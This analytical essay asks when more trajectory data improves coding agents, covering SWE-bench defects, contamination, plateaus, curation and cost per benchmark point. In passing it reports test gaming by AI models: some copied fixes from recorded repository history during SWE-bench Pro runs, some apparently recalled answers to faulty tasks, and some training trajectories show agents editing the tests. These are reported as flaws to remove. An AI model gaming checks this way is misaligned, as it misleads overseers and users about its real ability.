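Faulty tests lower the highest score an agent can reach. OpenAI found them in 59.4% of 138 problems, which is 82 tasks or 16.4% of the benchmark, so an agent that solved every sound task would score about 84%. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page gives an earlier estimate of the error rate, 5% to 10%, which would put the highest score between 90% and 95%. Song and colleagues' model scored 57.8%, so it had 42.2 points left to gain if every task is solvable and 25.8 if 16.4% are not. If doubling the data closed a tenth of that gap, the score would rise by 4.2 points in the first case and 2.6 in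 the second.

Memorised tasks raise the start of the curve and flatten it. With 16.4% of tasks faulty (*f*) and 10% memorised (*c*), an agent whose true success rate doubles from 20% to 40% would go from 24.7% to 39.4% on the benchmark, so a 20-point gain would look like about 15 points. If the agent also solves some of the faulty tasks from memory, as GPT-5.2 seems to have done, the ceiling rises again, but the extra points come from recall.

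This calculation assumes that memorisation stays constant along the curve. It does if the test tasks were in the base model's pretraining data, because every point on the curve starts from the same base model. If the new training data contain test tasks or close relatives of them, *c* grows with the dataset. Suppose *c* rises from 5% to 10% when the dataset doubles, while the true success rate stays at 20%. The score then rises from 20.7% to 24.7%, which looks the same as an ordinary gain from more data. Yang and colleagues avoided this by leaving the benchmark's repositories out of their training data, and Liang and colleagues kept their training and test repositories separate.

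OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The forum post *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* reports an audit of the whole set and puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. Yet the best models' pass rate had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, even a model that solved every sound task would have had to pass about a third of the broken ones to score that high. Some broken tasks have tests so lenient that an incomplete fix can pass, which raises the curve without any gain in ability.

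Some models also found the answers during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied fixes from the repositories' recorded history. Epoch AI prevents this on SWE-bench Verified by deleting all history later than the issue the agent has to fix.

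Defects on this scale can hide a small slope in the learning curve. Liang and colleagues measured a gain of about ten of SWE-bench Pro's 731 tasks between 101 and 1,000 source tasks, and OpenAI estimates that about 220 of the 731 are broken. A team that keeps its results for each task can drop the tasks it knows are broken and redraw the curve without rerunning the agents.

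## Whether something other than data sets the limit

The argument for buying data assumes that nothing else would improve the agent more for the same cost. A rising curve doesn't test that assumption, even with a sound benchmark and fair training runs. The team also needs evidence about the alternatives, such as a larger model, a different training method or a better selection from the trajectories it already has. A team with a flat curve needs the same evidence, because another model or method may still learn from the same data.

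### Training error and test error

*Machine Learning Yearning* (2018), a handbook by Andrew Ng, explains a simple test for whether a model lacks data. A developer measures the model's error on its training examples and on new ones, and compares both with a target. A model that gets 1% of its training examples wrong and 11% of new ones has learned its examples without learning the general rule, so more examples should help. A model that gets 15% of its training examples wrong and 16% of new ones does poorly even on examples it has already seen, so Ng would try a larger model instead of collecting more data.

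A larger training set is harder to fit, so training error usually rises as data are added, while test error falls towards it. Test error seldom drops below training error, so if training error is already above the target, more data of the same kind will not bring test error down to the target.

For an agent, training error can mean two things. One is how badly the model predicts the next token of its training trajectories. This is easy to measure but a poor guide, since Kopiczko and colleagues found that reasoning models kept improving on tests until they had nearly memorised their training data. The other is how often the agent fails when it attempts its training tasks again in their environments. This is closer to what Ng meant, but the training tasks are mostly ones that the teacher could solve, so they may be easier than the benchmark. That difference alone could explain a gap between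 the agent's scores on the training tasks and on the benchmark.

For mismatched data, Ng recommends holding out some examples from the same source as the training set. For an agent, these would be tasks that come from the same repositories as the training tasks and passed the same filters. The table below gives made-up results for three agents that all score 40% on the benchmark but have different problems.

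| Training tasks | Held-out tasks from the same source | Benchmark | Likely limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 50% | 40% | Too few tasks |
| 52% | 50% | 40% | Model or method too weak |
| 85% | 82% | 40% | Training tasks too unlike the benchmark |

With 200 tasks in each of the first two columns, the check takes 400 attempts by an agent the team already has. The gap between the columns then has a standard error of at most five points, which is small enough to distinguish a gap of 35 points from a gap of two.

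One published result allows a rough version of this check. After supervised fine-tuning, Song and colleagues trained their model by reinforcement learning on tasks from the same distribution as the fine-tuning data. Its average reward at the start of this training was about 0.35, which implies that it solved fewer than 40% of the tasks, although it had scored 57.8% on SWE-bench Verified. By Ng's reasoning, such a low score on familiar kinds of tasks suggests that the model or the method sets the limit. However, Song and colleagues had removed the tasks that the teachers always solved, so the remaining tasks were probably harder than the benchmark's.

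How an agent fails can also show what limits it. Tao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Lego*, fine-tuned coding agents on about 18,000 trajectories and sorted the failed attempts after each pass over the data. Early on, the largest group of failures (39%) came from agents that had not reproduced the bug. That problem soon disappeared, and 35% of failures then came from running out of turns. Later, in most failed attempts, the agent edited the wrong place or wrote a wrong fix. If an agent mostly runs out of turns, a team can try raising the turn limit before buying more data.

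### Plateaus that had other causes

*OS-Genesis* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) reported an early example of a plateau in agents that operate phones and websites. The researchers had a program click through apps, then had GPT-4o write tasks based on what the clicks revealed and carry them out. When they trained models on increasingly large subsets of the resulting trajectories, performance on AndroidWorld, a test on a simulated phone, rose and then leveled off. They attributed this to the models' limited capacity, as well as to limits in the exploration and in GPT-4o's ability to complete the tasks.

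Their other results fit the explanation about the data generator better. With 1,000 trajectories, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 17.0% and a 4-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 15.2%, so doubling the model's size gained less than two points. Changing how GPT-4o generated the data made a much larger difference. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 6.3% after training on 1,000 trajectories of tasks that GPT-4o had invented before exploring the apps, 9.8% with 1,500 such trajectories, and 17.4% with 1,000 from the new pipeline. GPT-4o, which generated the training data, completed only 23.7% of the AndroidWorld tasks itself.

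In a newer experiment, a change of method overcame a plateau. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the first 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens of the same trajectories. Over eight attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench 1.0, the models succeeded 78, 97, 111 and 110 times, respectively. Going from 12,000 to 16,000 tokens lengthened training from 35 to 51 hours but did not increase successes.

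They then trained the model on the openings of the trajectories, followed by only the later parts to which it already assigned the highest probability. This raised the successes at 16,000 tokens from 110 to 126. Using half of the later parts still gave 122 successes and cut training time by 23%. The later parts were therefore useful, but the model could not learn from them with the usual method. The reported errors of two or three successes come from repeated tests of the trained models, so they don't include variation between training runs.

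Reinforcement learning is the most common next step when supervised fine-tuning levels off. After Song and colleagues' supervised training plateaued, it raised the success rate of their 32-billion-parameter model from 57.8% to 61.4% and that of a 4-billion-parameter model from 27.6% to 33.4%. Given the typical variation between test runs, the larger model's gain of 3.6 points is less than two standard errors, and the smaller model's gain is nearly three. The training used no new kind of task, so the existing tasks were still useful for training once the model could learn from its own attempts. *CUA-Master* (2026), a paper on a computer-use agent, also adds reinforcement learning after supervised training "to break through the capability plateau".

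The teacher also limits an agent that learns by imitation. Shen and colleagues note that students sometimes beat their teachers, but only by modest margins. Once a student comes close to its teacher, doubling the number of that teacher's trajectories again adds little. Switching to a stronger teacher solves this until no stronger one exists. At that point, Shen and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to be the only way to improve further.

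Reinforcement learning can also fail because of how it treats unfinished attempts. When Song and colleagues trained their agent, about 20% of early attempts ran out of time or turns before the agent submitted anything, although about a quarter of those had already fixed the bug. They first followed an earlier project and gave these attempts no reward, and training collapsed. Training became stable when they submitted the unfinished work automatically and gave it half the usual reward if it passed.

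### More trajectories or better ones

A team with a fixed budget can also spend it on choosing better trajectories instead of adding more. *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning* (Han, 2026) compares the two. Han scored trajectories on efficiency, such as how rarely the agent repeated an error, and on style, such as how varied its actions were. Han then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 500, 1,000 or 2,000 trajectories, using either random ones or the highest-scoring ones from a pool of 32,161 successful trajectories. Models of this size solve only about 1% of SWE-bench Verified, so Han measured the error in predicting held-out trajectories instead of the solve rate.

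Doubling the data from 500 to 1,000 trajectories cut this error by about 0.060, or 12.7%, while choosing the best trajectories cut it by about 0.003, so doubling helped about 18 times as much. At 2,000 trajectories, selection cut the error by 0.014, about half as much as the last doubling of random data had. Han reads this as an early sign that selection becomes more valuable as datasets grow.

That sign depends on which test trajectories are used. The main test set was the top 10% of trajectories by the same score Han used to select the training data. Han also reported the error on ordinary trajectories, where the advantage disappears.

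| Training trajectories | High-scoring test set: random data | High-scoring test set: selected data | Ordinary test set: random data | Ordinary test set: selected data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.474 | 0.470 | 0.488 | 0.488 |
| 1,000 | 0.414 | 0.411 | 0.427 | 0.428 |
| 2,000 | 0.387 | 0.373 | 0.394 | 0.394 |

Training on tidy trajectories improved the model's predictions of tidy trajectories but not of others. The benefit of more data is probably also overstated, because every model made two passes over its data, so doubling the number of trajectories doubled the number of updates.

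The best 2,000 trajectories were the top 6% of the pool, so a team needs to collect 32,000 successful ones to select them. It could then train on all 32,000 instead. Selecting so strictly makes sense if training is the main expense, or if the rest of the data would make the agent worse.

Filtering whole trajectories seems to improve success rates only a little. In Tao and colleagues' experiment, an agent trained on about 14,600 successful trajectories scored 40.4% on SWE-bench Verified. Dropping about 500 poor ones, such as those in which the agent had edited the tests, gave 41.0%. Adding 4,000 failed attempts that had at least found the right file gave 42.2%. Each gain is smaller than the typical variation between test runs, but the failed attempts clearly did no great harm. Shen and colleagues found that how strictly they checked trajectories barely affected the result at the scales they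 tested. In Han's experiment, keeping only successful trajectories was no better than choosing at random from successes and failures together.

Selecting tasks by difficulty did better in one case, where Song and colleagues gained 3.6 points by dropping tasks that the teachers always or never solved. Working on single steps also seems to help. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) argues that a trajectory is only as useful as its weakest step, because the student learns to imitate the mistakes even if the final fix passes the tests. Tao and colleagues kept the mistakes visible to the model but did not train it to reproduce them, which added 2.2 points for their 32-billion-parameter model and 2.0 for their 8-billion-parameter model. Presenting short trajectories before long ones added another 0.8 and 0.4 points, and neither change needed more data.

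### What a doubling costs

Each doubling needs as many new examples as the team has already collected, and each successful trajectory can take many attempts. Zeng, Li and colleagues report how often each teacher model solved the Skywork-SWE tasks. OpenAI's o3-mini solved 15.9%, so collecting 8,000 more successes with it would take about 50,000 attempts. It would take about 40,000 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which solved 20.2%, and about 143,000 with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 5.6%. Dividing each teacher's successes by its success rate gives a total of roughly 70,000 attempts for the existing 8,447 successes, which later filtering cut to 8,209. With the same mix of teachers, the next doubling would take another 70,000 attempts and the one after that 140,000.

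New tasks also cost money. *SWE-Next* ran 102,582 candidate tasks to keep 2,308, or one in 44. Zeng, Li and colleagues kept 10,169 of 146,568 and needed about 12 terabytes to store the environments. Tasks with planted bugs cost less because many can share one environment. They also produce more successes. Tao and colleagues got 9,100 successful trajectories from 13,710 tasks with planted bugs, but only 5,010 from 18,409 tasks with real bugs. However, the planted bugs were simpler, and their fixes changed 19 lines on average, compared with 138 for the real bugs.

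These costs give a rule for when to stop buying data. Let *c* be the cost of one usable trajectory, *n* the number the team already has and *b* the gain per doubling. The next doubling costs *cn*, so each point costs *cn/b*. If another change offers points at a price *p*, more data is the better buy only while

$$n < \frac{b\,p}{c}$$

Suppose a teacher's attempt costs $0.50 and 16% of attempts succeed, so each successful trajectory costs about $3.13. If each doubling of the data adds 4.3 points, going from 8,000 to 16,000 trajectories would cost $25,000, or about $5,800 per point. If a change of method costs $5,000 and adds 3.6 points, it costs about $1,400 per point. Doubling the data is then cheaper per point only for datasets smaller than about 1,900 trajectories. If failed attempts are as useful as successes, as the filtering results suggest they might be, each usable trajectory costs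 $0.50 and that threshold rises to about 12,000.

A team can usually make a given change of method only once, but it can always double its data again. The team can therefore use the rule to choose its next step, which may well be to change the method before going back to buying data.

Better ways of making trajectories can also lower *c*. Shen and colleagues estimate that their method, which needs no tests, matches the performance of SWE-smith at 1/57 of the cost and that of an earlier reinforcement learning system at 1/26. The estimated savings reflect both cheaper and better trajectories. The estimates come from fitted learning curves, so any error in the shape of those curves also affects the estimated costs.

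### Comparing the alternatives

The table compares gains on SWE-bench Verified, most of them from changes that needed no new tasks.

| Change | Gain in points | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling 8,209 trajectories (forecast from SWE-Gym and Skywork-SWE) | 4.3 | 50,000 to 70,000 teacher attempts |
| Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning, 32 billion parameters (Song and colleagues) | 3.6 | Live environments during training |
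| Selecting tasks by difficulty (Song and colleagues) | 3.6 | Several teacher attempts per task |
| Ignoring mistaken steps and ordering by length, 32 billion parameters (Tao and colleagues) | 3.8 | Almost nothing |
| 32 billion parameters instead of 8 billion (Tao and colleagues) | 10.4 | About four times the computation, in training and in use |
| Eight attempts per task, with a model choosing the best (Song and colleagues) | 12.4 | Eight times the cost of every use, plus the choosing model |
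| Tools for looking up definitions in the code, tested on two teacher models (Song and colleagues) | 1.4 to 2.0 | Some engineering, no training |

These gains come from different models and recipes, so a team should not expect to reproduce them exactly or add them up. Song and colleagues' reinforcement learning added 3.6 points when the agent made one attempt per task, but only 0.6 points, from 70.2% to 70.8%, when it made eight.

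Some of the costs recur with every use. If an attempt by the trained agent costs $0.10, making eight attempts instead of one adds $0.70 to every task. Over 10,000 tasks that is $7,000, or about $560 for each of the 12.4 points. Over 100,000 tasks it is about $5,600 per point, close to the $5,800 per point for data in the example above. A team that expects to use its agent for more tasks than that would do better to buy the data. The same reasoning applies to a larger model.

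The table also shows why developers so often conclude that they need more data. Doubling the data produces one of the larger gains that don't make the agent more expensive to run. The case for data is even stronger when a developer has no trajectories yet. Tao and colleagues' dataset raised their 32-billion-parameter model from 23.2% to 48.8%, far more than any other change they made. But that gain came from the first 18,000 trajectories, and the next 18,000 would add much less.

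### The crossed experiment

A team can compare the effect of more data with that of another change by varying both in one experiment. It trains with the current recipe on a quarter of the data and on all of it, then does the same with the change, which could be a larger model, a new training method or a different filter. If the change affects how the model trains, each of the four combinations needs its own suitable training schedule.

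In the constructed example below, the current recipe gains two points per doubling, and the alternative could turn out in three ways.

| Recipe | 2,000 trajectories | 8,000 trajectories | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 30% | 34% | 2.0 |
| Alternative, parallel curve | 36% | 40% | 2.0 |
| Alternative, steeper curve | 33% | 43% | 5.0 |
| Alternative, flatter curve | 38% | 39% | 0.5 |

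If the curves are parallel, the alternative and more data help independently, and the team can buy whichever costs less per point. If the alternative's curve is steeper, the old recipe could not make full use of the data. The team should switch first, and more data will then help more than the old curve suggested. If the alternative's curve is flatter, the new recipe learns more from 2,000 trajectories than the old one did from 8,000, and buying more of the same data would be a poor use of money.

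The difference between the two slopes is harder to measure than either slope because it depends on four noisy scores. If each run has an error of 1.8 points, one run of each combination gives the difference a standard error of 1.8 points per doubling. Three runs of each reduce this to 1.0, which is enough to distinguish the steeper curve from the parallel one, but not the flatter curve from the parallel one. The twelve runs require 6,000 test attempts and, if both recipes use the same compute, as much training as 7.5 runs on the full data. This is a small experiment compared with the 50,000 teacher attempts in a doubling. OpenSWE's comparison of two model sizes had the right design, but the difference in slope was too small to separate from noise.

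The smaller of Jain and colleagues' two models levelled off while the larger was still improving on the same data, so model size set the limit for the smaller one. Shen and colleagues varied both the amount and the source of the data to see whether a coding agent could specialise in one repository, the web framework Django. Their model matched its teacher on Django tasks when trained on 8,000 trajectories from Django alone, at a cost of about $1,300. It still fell short of the teacher when trained on twice as many trajectories from other repositories. A team with only the second curve could have kept adding general data when it needed data from Django.
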